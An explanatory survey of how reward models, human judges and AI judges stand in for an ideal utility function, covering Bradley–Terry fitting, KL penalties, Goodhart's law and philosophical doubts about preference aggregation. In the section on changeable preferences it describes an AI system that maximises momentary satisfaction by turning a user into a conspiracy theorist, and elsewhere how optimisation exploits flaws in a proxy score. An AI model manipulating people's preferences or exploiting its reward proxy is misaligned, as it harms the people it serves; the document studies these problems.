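# Approximating an ideal utility function with learned models and human judgement

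## The ideal utility function and its stand-ins

A utility function assigns a number to every possible result, with higher numbers for better results. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose. Developers of AI systems use them in training, which adjusts a system so that its outputs score higher. In chess, the score comes from the rules, which define when a game is a win, a loss or a draw. No such rules exist for an email, a summary of a report or a piece of medical advice, so developers train on a substitute, which can be a person's verdict, the output of a neural network that imitates such verdicts, or the verdict of another AI system.

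The ideal utility function would give every output the score it truly deserves. Learned models and human judgement serve as substitutes for it. Such a function may not exist, but most technical work assumes that it does and examines how closely a substitute can approximate it and what goes wrong where the two differ.

### Tasks, outputs and a "golden utility"

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) introduce a notation for the problem in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*. Their paper is mainly an argument about how people might supervise systems far more capable than themselves, with some small experiments. A task x could be "Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" or a delicate situation in which the system might do harm. The system's output y is the proof or the action. The ideal utility function U assigns a number to each output. (Strictly,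 U may also need to depend on the task, but Kim and colleagues omit x for brevity.) Since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, its quality on a task is the average, or expected value, of U(y) over the answers it might give.

U covers both competence (doing what the instructions ask) and conformity to values (doing what the system ought to do). A correct proof raises U, and so does refusing to help a poisoner.

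Nobody has U, so supervision means, in Kim and colleagues' words, "approximating the unavailable golden utility U with parameterized models or humans". They write the approximation as Û. A parameterised model is a neural network, with many internal numbers that training can adjust. An expert's considered opinion is also a Û, perhaps a very good one, and it can differ from U just as a network's score can.

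Kim and colleagues treat finding a good Û as equivalent to supplying good training examples, which are pairs of a task and a good output. A developer with a good Û can get such examples by having the system write a thousand answers to each task and keeping the ones that Û scores highest. In the other direction, a developer who has good examples but no Û can produce one by fitting a function that scores the examples above the system's ordinary attempts. Errors in either the examples or Û carry over to the other.

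The two are equivalent in what they would achieve, but the effort they require can be very different. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, base their research programme on the assumption that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. Someone who could never write a good novel can often tell that one novel is better than another. If the assumption holds, people can train systems to do things that they cannot do themselves. Leike and colleagues make an exception for yes-or-no questions, which are as hard to mark as to answer. They think judging becomes easier than answering again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than finding it.

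Kim and colleagues also separate a system's capacity from its capability. Capacity is the information, knowledge and skills the system contains, and capability is the expected utility of what it does, averaged over tasks. A model acquires most of its capacity in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, while its capability depends mainly on the shorter training that follows. A model can have knowledge that it doesn't act on. Language models, for example, readily recognise harmful content but often produce it anyway.

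The distinction matters because of how Kim and colleagues define success. They consider an ordinary system aligned when its utility comes within a small margin of a human's. That definition fails for a system that should do far better than any human, because human performance is then a minimum rather than a target. For such a system, they require its lead over humans in capability to match its lead in capacity, which means it should perform as well as its knowledge allows. This is a sensible goal, but anyone checking whether a system has met it must still estimate U, because capability is defined through U. The definition also needs a common scale for what a system knows and how well it acts.

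### Why nobody can consult U

For most tasks the user cannot write U down. Leike and colleagues observe that people often understand what they want only implicitly. Formulas used in place of U tend to work poorly. One example is BLEU, a score translation researchers have long used that counts the word sequences a machine's translation shares with a human one. Leike and colleagues class it among measures that are poor proxies for real performance and that yield degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

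Stating a goal exactly is hard even in mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) went through five versions of a goal for mathematical problem solving. The first, "Solve as many unsolved problems as possible", invites wrong proofs, so he added that someone must verify them. A verified proof may still be one that no human understands, so he added clear communication. But a text can be so polished that its hard steps look routine, so he added that other mathematicians must digest and accept the result. Finally, he asked that it enter the definitive theory of the field, and he labels this version "final attempt?". Each revision came from finding a way to satisfy the previous wording while missing its point, and this method can't show when no such ways remain.

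A separate obstacle is that training requires too many judgements for a person to supply, even one who would get every judgement right. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts according to the reward it gets, can take weeks of continuous play to master a single Atari game, and Leike and colleagues point out that grading every move is usually impractical. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how training against an imperfect score affects true quality. Human labels were also too expensive for the number of measurements this required, so the study used a fixed model in place of human judges and generated 100,000 comparisons from it.

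Sometimes the judge is unable to assess the output. Kim and colleagues' running example is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. They argue that a mediocre mathematician could not assess a novel proof by an AI system, and that even an expert might fail. Later, on 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found while working with Anthropic's model Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only source code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

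In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof as correct by the next day, and nobody had to read its 17 million lines of code. Dozens of people compiled the code, several independent programs checked the exported proof, and two tools confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts still had to use their own judgement to vet that formal statement, which is short enough for them to do so.

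For the correctness of a formal proof, there is a Û that hardly differs from U. This is a large exception for mathematics, but it depends on a goal that someone can state formally and a computer can check. Medical advice and the rest of Tao's list have no such formal statement. The same communities also say they look forward to work that explains the proof's new ideas.

People also disagree. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human judgements, prints two short AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question that no fact can settle. When a whole population judges, someone has to combine its preferences, and Lambert cites impossibility theorems from social choice theory, which show that no method of doing this can meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once. Leike and colleagues set aside the question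 of whose preferences should count, though they call it obviously important. Kim and colleagues assume a single U that defines what is good for everybody. Both choices are reasonable for technical work, but they leave open which function Û is supposed to approximate.

These obstacles require different remedies. More money buys more labels, but it does not help a judge who cannot follow the argument or a panel whose members want different things.

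### A person, a fitted model, an AI judge

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the process as a chain from an ideal goal to a formalised goal, then to the trained models and their evaluation. The ideal goal, a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, is ambiguous. The formalised goal approximates it with something definite, such as the preferences of a group of annotators. Developers have three common ways of constructing a formalised goal.

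The simplest stand-in for U is a person's judgement. The judge reads the task and either marks one output or picks the better of two. Marking well requires the person's estimate, Û, to be close to U on each output, while comparing well requires only the difference between the two scores to be right, as Kim and colleagues note. A constant error therefore cancels, so a judge who gives every output two points too many still picks the better one. Errors that favour one kind of output do not cancel. If a judge likes confident prose, the more confident answer gains in every comparison, and averaging over a panel helps only to the extent that its members do not share that preference. Lambert adds that people's preferences shift while they label a long run of examples, and that how a screen displays the options affects the choice.

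Since people are slow, developers usually collect a limited number of comparisons and fit a reward model to them. This is a neural network, often a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. Call that number r(x, y). The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers output y₁ to output y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

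Dividing through by the numerator shows that only the difference between the scores matters. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices the judges really made become as probable as possible. Equivalently, it minimises the loss

Loss = −average of log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

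over all the recorded pairs. Suppose that the network puts one answer two points above another. If the judge agreed, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss; if the judge chose the other answer, it adds about 2.13. The network pays heavily for confident mistakes, and its scores move until they fit the comparisons as well as they can.

Under this formula, adding ten to every score changes no probability, so the scores have no natural zero, and Gao and colleagues recentre their models before comparing them. The model also places all outputs on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If half the judges love an answer that the other half hate, its scores show something near indifference. Lambert describes this as compressing many dimensions into one scalar. The loss rewards agreement with the judges, so a reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly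 would also reproduce their mistakes. A reward model's distance from U therefore comes from both the judges' own error and the network's error in imitating them.

An AI judge replaces the person who compares outputs. Developers write down principles, for example that an answer should be truthful and should not help anyone commit a crime. They give a language model the principles, the task and two outputs, and ask which output fits the principles better. Its choices can serve directly as verdicts or, like human choices, as comparison data for a reward model. This is cheap, and anyone can read and dispute the principles. But writing down principles has a milder form of the problem with writing down U. "Be helpful" settles few hard cases, and the judge's own training determines the rest. Kim and colleagues also worry about systems that grade themselves or their close successors. Such a judge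 tends to overrate output that looks familiar, a bias they call self-preference, and when all the supervision comes from AI, errors can accumulate from one round to the next.

### Training against the proxy

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's textbook, commonly called the RLHF Book, describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. In the third step, which repeats many thousands of times, the system receives a prompt and writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the system's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human has to look at any particular answer, and the procedure never uses U.

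A reward model has seen only certain kinds of output, mostly ones like those the system wrote before the loop began. Its scores for very different outputs are guesses. Developers therefore keep track of how far the system has moved, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting system answers x with y, and π(y|x) for the same probability after training. Then

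KL(π‖π₀) = average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], over answers y drawn from the trained system

The divergence between the trained system and the original is zero when they behave identically, and grows as the trained system favours answers that the original rarely gave. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If the original chose evenly among eight answers and the trained system always gives one of them, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1 nats.

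The KL penalty puts this quantity into the objective. Training then maximises

average of Û(x, y) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the price of moving away. Sun and colleagues restate a known result about this objective: the system that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(Û(x, y)/β). Take two answers that were equally likely at the start and whose proxy scores differ by two points. With β at 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.5 it becomes about 55 times as likely, and with no penalty at all the best policy is to give the top-scoring answer every time. The penalty does nothing to correct Û. It limits how hard the system can lean on it.

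One can also solve the formula for the proxy score. Given the starting system π₀ and the trained system π, the score of an answer y to a task x is β × log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], plus a term that is the same for every answer to that task. This makes the equivalence that Kim and colleagues assert exact, because a scoring function determines a distribution of good outputs, which in turn determines the scoring function up to that term. A popular method called direct preference optimisation uses this fact to fit the system directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, though the judges' choices are still the proxy.

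Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to apply pressure, and it changes no parameters. The system writes n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the original system has a formula of its own, which Gao and colleagues use:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a large n adds only about 0.7 nats. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n does for a similar gain in score.

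### Goodhart's law, and twenty answers

The economist Charles Goodhart first made the observation behind Goodhart's law about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The usual explanation is that a measure tracks a goal only under the conditions in which people have observed the two together, and that optimizing the measure changes those conditions. Tao (2026) applies the law to mathematics, where solving famous problems used to go along with new ideas, trained students and better textbooks, and so could serve as a proxy for them. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists objected in September 2026 that AI companies were now pursuing solutions as a benchmark, and that solutions are "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

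As stated, the law is too imprecise to help engineers much. They cannot use it to work out how far they can optimise a given proxy before it fails, or why a proxy that looks accurate should fail at all. A small made-up example helps with the second point.

Suppose 20 answers to one question have ideal utilities from 20 for the best down to 1 for the worst. A proxy ranks the best 19 in the correct order but puts the worst answer above them. It gets only the 19 pairs that include the worst answer wrong, so it orders 171 of the 190 possible pairs (90%) correctly. The proxy would score well in a test on random pairs, even though choosing its top-rated answer gives the worst one.

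The failure appears gradually. Suppose the system draws n of the 20 answers at random and selects the one the proxy ranks highest. The proxy's ranking uses the same scale, from 20 for the top answer to 1 for the bottom one. The averages are as follows.

| Answers drawn (n) | Proxy score of the pick | Ideal utility of the pick | Chance that the pick is the worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 5% |
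| 2 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 10% |
| 4 | 16.8 | 13.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 19.1 | 10.1 | 50% |
| 20 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

A little selection improves the average result, which is best at four draws. Ten draws do slightly worse than picking at random, and twenty do far worse, even though the proxy score keeps rising. The proxy is the same in every row, but drawing more answers makes it more likely that the candidates include the one it badly overrates, which is selected whenever it is present.

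A second proxy also ranks 19 of the 20 answers correctly, but it puts the best answer last. It too orders 171 of 190 pairs correctly, and its top-rated answer is the second best of the twenty, which few people would complain about. The two proxies have the same average accuracy but give very different results when used for optimisation, because optimisation depends on accuracy at the top of the ranking, and a test on random pairs mostly measures accuracy elsewhere. How often real reward models err like the first proxy is an empirical question.

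The table has a column for ideal utility only because its numbers are invented, whereas a developer with a real system has only the proxy column. Asking a more careful judge produces another proxy, and two proxies that agree may both be right or share a mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest testing systems in simplified settings, watching for trends as models grow, and convening panels of experts. Each of these methods replaces U with some proxy Û, and Kim and colleagues concede that a complete method of evaluation remains an open challenge. Other researchers reason about what U could be, or assume one in a theorem and derive the consequences. Some experimenters use a fixed model as U or hide a known answer from the supervisor, while others observe how a system's outputs turn out in use. All of them need a way to measure how far a proxy is from something nobody can observe.

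## Philosophical arguments: is there an ideal to approximate?

A proxy can approximate U only if U exists. Philosophers and some computer scientists have asked what kind of function U could be, and several doubt that any such function exists. Some of their objections, if correct, would leave nothing to approximate, while others would only replace U with a different target.

### Candidates for the ideal

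Suppose a man with a gambling habit tells an AI assistant to move his savings into his betting account. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that a system could align with, and here they can lead to different actions. A system that follows instructions moves all the money. One that follows intentions moves only what he can spare this month, if that is what he meant. One that follows revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour, might top up the account before he asks. One that follows informed preferences, meaning what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts, including the odds, would probably leave the money alone. So would one that serves his interests, meaning what is good for him whether or not he wants it. A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, so it has to consider whether half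 the savings belong to his wife.

Present preferences are the easiest of these to learn, because people express them in what they say and do. But Gabriel points out that people want things that harm them, and sometimes want to harm others. Deprived people may also have learned to ask for very little, so a system that satisfies their preferences would keep them deprived.

One remedy is to correct the preferences. The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, separates actual preferences from informed ones, roughly those that people would have if they knew everything relevant. The philosopher Peter Railton asked what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. A gambler's fully informed self might not need software that blocks betting sites, but would want the actual gambler to install it. Gabriel objects to informed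 preferences because knowledge and logic do not guarantee decent aims, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a more ambitious correction called coherent extrapolated volition. It is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown into the people they wish they were. "Coherent" means that it covers only matters on which these extrapolated wishes agree. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues see no clear way to put the idea into practice (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

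An objective good would not depend on anyone's wishes. Most accounts of well-being include health, security, education and relationships, and Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and a system should not help with it. Gabriel therefore favours aligning systems with values instead. He argues that developers need not first settle whether objective values exist, because in practice a system can only align with people's beliefs about them. Since those beliefs conflict, he wants a fair process for choosing principles rather than a search for the one true moral theory.

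If Gabriel is right, people partly choose U rather than discover it. Two developers could therefore build excellent proxies for different targets, and their systems could treat the gambler differently. Evidence that one proxy matches its target would not show whether the other proxy matches its own.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides

The main reason to expect a U based on preferences is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as a 30% chance of a week in Rome and otherwise a week at home. The theorem has four axioms:

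- **Completeness:** the person prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** preferences change smoothly with the probabilities, so if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives if both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

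If a person's preferences meet all four, there is a utility function U such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

The numbers come from the person's own choices. We give the best outcome, Rome, a utility of 1 and the worst, a week at work, a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between a guaranteed week at home and a gamble with a 60% chance of Rome and a 40% chance of work, the week at home has a utility of 0.6.

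The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any function aU + b, with a above zero, leads to the same choices, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is therefore meaningless. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they are the same on every such scale. Here, the gain in utility from work to home is one and a half times the gain from home to Rome.

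This is less than a developer needs. The theorem turns preferences into numbers but doesn't show which preferences are worth satisfying. Even a sadist has a utility function if their preferences are consistent. The theorem also doesn't allow comparisons between people, because each person's scale is arbitrary. And U can exist without anyone being able to write it down. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, based on work by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, that a complete utility function is impossible to specify. Pursuing a goal in the real world means keeping many interacting variables within limits, and they have too many combinations for any physical computer to evaluate. That rules out a table that scores every outcome, but a function can also be a rule. For example, a rule that adds up cost and travel time can rank countless journeys that nobody has listed. Ashby's point is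 still a good reason to expect any written U to leave things out.

### Values that resist a common scale

Critics attack the completeness axiom most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe personal risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. Someone facing this choice may prefer neither option, yet not be indifferent between them.

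Philosophers distinguish being indifferent from being torn by slightly improving one option, for example by adding $100 to the offer of moving. An indifferent person would now move, because any improvement breaks a tie. Someone who is torn between freedom and security would probably remain torn. No utility function can describe this person, because equal scores for staying and moving would make moving with $100 score higher than staying, and unequal scores would mean the person had a preference all along. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences, and conclude that a utility function at best approximates what people prefer.

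Defenders of completeness reply that gaps in preferences can cost people money. Suppose a woman has an offer of moving with $100, and she has no preference between staying and moving, with or without the money. She might swap the offer for staying, then swap staying for moving without the $100. She would have lost $100 and gained nothing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that she can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Since she turned down moving with $100, she would refuse to move without it, and she could keep the gap in her preferences. This answer seems sufficient, and it removes the main argument that a rational agent must have a utility function U.

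Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reasons, such as honesty or health, that would show how the person would judge a new case. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly question whether satisfying preferences amounts to respecting values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user and refuses to harm other people.

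Under this proposal, a reward model is still a Û, but U becomes the degree to which an output meets a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score in narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade off their values, for instance price against quality when buying groceries. They also observe that the people who compare outputs for training usually judge them against a standard, such as how well a response follows the instructions, rather than by what they would personally enjoy. On this view, their answers are data from which a system learns "some approximation of these standards".

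The change is larger for the emigration choice. A system that scored the two countries would steer everyone in the same circumstances toward the same country. But U could still score the advice without ranking the options, for example on whether it is accurate and explains what the person would give up with each option.

### Combining people's interests

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that when a system serves many people, the axioms leave only one general form for combining their interests. Suppose that every person meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the system does too, that they all share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum:

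U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not provide the weights. Since each person's scale is arbitrary, doubling the numbers in U₁ doubles that person's influence unless w₁ is halved to compensate. Choosing weights requires a judgement about how one person's gains compare with another's, and preferences alone cannot supply it. (Reward models fitted to many annotators merge them by a different rule, equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count.)

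In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that for some decisions no satisfactory combination exists. He is not much worried by Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining voters' rankings, the best-known impossibility theorem in social choice theory. Arrow ruled out comparing how strongly people feel and required a system that gives voters no reason to misreport their rankings, but AI systems may not face these constraints. Eckersley relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. The simplest of these combines four judgements that most people find hard to reject.

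1. Start with 1,000 people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100. Raise them to 101 and add a million people whose lives are just worth living, at level 1. This does not make things worse.
2. Give everyone level 2 instead. If the added group is large enough, the equal population is at least as good as the unequal one.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better.
4. Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living, however large. Suppose that the original 1,000 people are such a population.

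The first three judgements imply that the huge population at level 3 is better than the original 1,000 people, but the fourth implies that it is not. A function that gives every population a number must therefore violate at least one of the four.

Eckersley points out that learning the function from human feedback does not help, because the supervisors' choices contain the same conflict. A developer could give up one of the judgements. Some philosophers reject the fourth, and anyone who simply adds up welfare must reject it too. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a system while people agree so little about it. He prefers an objective that allows for uncertainty, and suggests two kinds.

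A partial ordering ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. It must leave at least two of the four comparisons in the cycle unranked, because if only one were unranked, the other three would determine it by transitivity. The alternative is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n judgements, the minimum is 1/n.

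The proof shows that no U is consistent with all four judgements at once, but it doesn't rule out a U that violates at least one of them. The result matters much more for some tasks than for others. Eckersley's examples include a medical system that allocates doctors' time and has to weigh lifespan, quality of life and fertility. A summary of a report, by contrast, rarely affects who will exist. He expects similar conflicts between goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but he conjectures most of these rather than proving them.

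### Preferences that a system can change

So far, each person's preferences have been assumed to stay fixed while a system tries to satisfy them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to forget this and order fast food, so the assistant cannot satisfy both requests.

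The problem is worse if the system can influence the person. Carroll and colleagues model this by replacing the single reward function R with a family R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each further exposure +100. Over three or more rounds, a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him. The original Bob would want neither self to be shown the theories, while the converted Bob would want both to be.

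Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which preferences count, and found a flaw in each.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| Initial | Those the person started with | Can lock them in, or make someone miserable for the sake of an old ambition |
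| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged | One set that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose the set |
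| Unambiguous improvement | All that the person could come to have, none of which may favour inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged objective. They see nothing wrong with such an objective if the chosen preferences are good, but choosing them is the hard part.

U still exists mathematically, because every row of the table defines a function that scores whole histories, including the changes in the person, but we need a reason to pick one. The same numbers could describe a teacher who introduces a reluctant pupil to music that the pupil comes to love, and most people would approve of that influence. Preferences alone therefore cannot determine U, even for one person whose every possible preference is known. Someone has to judge which kinds of change are legitimate. This hardly matters for a system that answers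 one factual question, but it may matter more than any error in the reward model for a companion that talks to someone daily for years. Kanwal and Tran (2026) would give up the single static objective and treat preferences as processes that people's experiences, including those with AI, continually reshape.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people with no theory of what is optimal still manage to help friends whose wishes change. An AI system might likewise reach acceptable compromises.

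### An adequate U, or a partial one

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, agrees that human preferences are contradictory, changeable and incomplete, and he treats U as something to build from them. He starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes mentally between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. His procedure collects these at roughly one moment in a person's life, using short hypothetical questions meant to disturb the person's thinking as little as possible. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to unfamiliar situations, weights them by strength and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others.

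Contradictions then become compromises. Armstrong imagines an altruist with murderous tendencies who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

He wants the result to be adequate, not elegant or uniquely correct. Different reasonable weights would produce different functions, and he hopes that all of them would avoid disasters. If so, even a poor approximation could be valuable. For example, a system might infer from people's dislike of pain that it should end all human relationships, since these sometimes hurt. But most people so clearly reject total loneliness that even a rough synthesis of their preferences should rule this out.

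The plan has large gaps. Someone who values happy experiences would need to know which physical systems are conscious before that preference could rank every possible world, and Armstrong concedes that standard machine learning cannot yet solve this problem. A weighted sum also sets an exchange rate between freedom and security, even if the person has none. Fixing U at one moment resembles the initial-preferences objective in the table and likewise risks locking those preferences in. Still, the plan shows that approximation does not require a single true U in anyone's head, because a proxy could approximate any member of a set of acceptable functions.

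Judging that a proxy has failed requires even less. The woman who cannot choose between the two countries would rank both of them above a third with neither freedom nor security. If a system that maximises some proxy puts her in that third country, the proxy has failed, even though nobody has settled how much freedom is worth. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a condition for such failures that requires only a possibly incomplete ordering of outcomes.

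A partial ordering can also be written as a set of utility functions, where one outcome is better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. A proxy is then wrong when it contradicts a ranking that all the functions share, and where their rankings differ there is no error to measure. The ordering covers most of the disasters that worry AI researchers, because people with very different values agree that they are disasters. But someone with only a partial ordering can often tell that one answer is worse than another but not by how much, and so cannot calculate the average utility that Kim and colleagues use to define a system's capability.

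## Mathematical results: what human judgement reveals about the ideal

Suppose that someone has a utility function U. Developers cannot observe U directly, but they can watch what the person does and ask which of two outputs the person prefers. If we set aside the cost of labels and let them watch and ask forever, whether they could work out U becomes a mathematical problem. The answer depends on what the developers assume about how people get from values to choices, and if they assume wrongly, more data does not correct the mistake.

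### One behaviour, three explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer what people want from what they do. Most of its methods assume that people act optimally, or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They modelled a person as a reward function R, which corresponds to U here, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The observer sees only the behaviour π and looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π.

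A woman who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and choose rationally. She may also hate it and always pick what she likes least, or she may drink it without having any preferences at all.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | R: 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R |
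| No goal | Produces her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

All three predict every action she takes in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot separate them. For any reward function, some planner turns it into her behaviour. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot safely help her. Whatever a system does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

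Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the woman's behaviour contains enough information to generate that behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three explanations in the table need only a line or two of code beyond what generates the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic explanation would need much more code to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine.

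Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it, and they label it a conjecture. A second problem does not depend on it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs, so the true explanation and its exact opposite are almost equally simple. (Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer has the shortest name.)

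The observer lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which specify what counts as roughly rational or which values are likely. Observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree that a friend has acted against his own interests.

The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption of this kind, because it has every judge choose the better output more often, which rules out anti-rational judges. This makes inference easy, since how often a judge picks one output over another gives the difference in utility between them, and enough comparisons give U up to an added constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) starts from a general version of this result. The result requires a single U behind all the choices and a judge who sees everything that matters, and real comparison data often has neither.

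### Judges who disagree

Annotators differ, and a reward model usually has no information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but is not among the reward model's inputs. It includes the judge's identity, the instructions the judge was following and passing lapses of attention. Since the model gives each answer only one score, it has to combine all these contexts somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. To calculate an answer's Borda count, one takes the share of judges who prefer it to each alternative and adds up the shares. (They divide by the number of answers, which leaves the order unchanged.)

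If the data covers all pairs equally, the fitted model's predicted wins for each answer, added up over its opponents, equal that answer's wins in the data. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank answer A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
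|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this data puts B about 0.3 points above A, which implies that 58% of judges would choose B over A, but only 40% do in the data.

If the developers leave C out, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so A wins even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. B led before because it beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time. The ranking depends on which answers are in the comparison data. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes as developers collect data.

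Annotators can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the majority in the example pretended to prefer C to B, B would fall to 0.8 and C would rise to 1.0, so A would rank first with 1.2.

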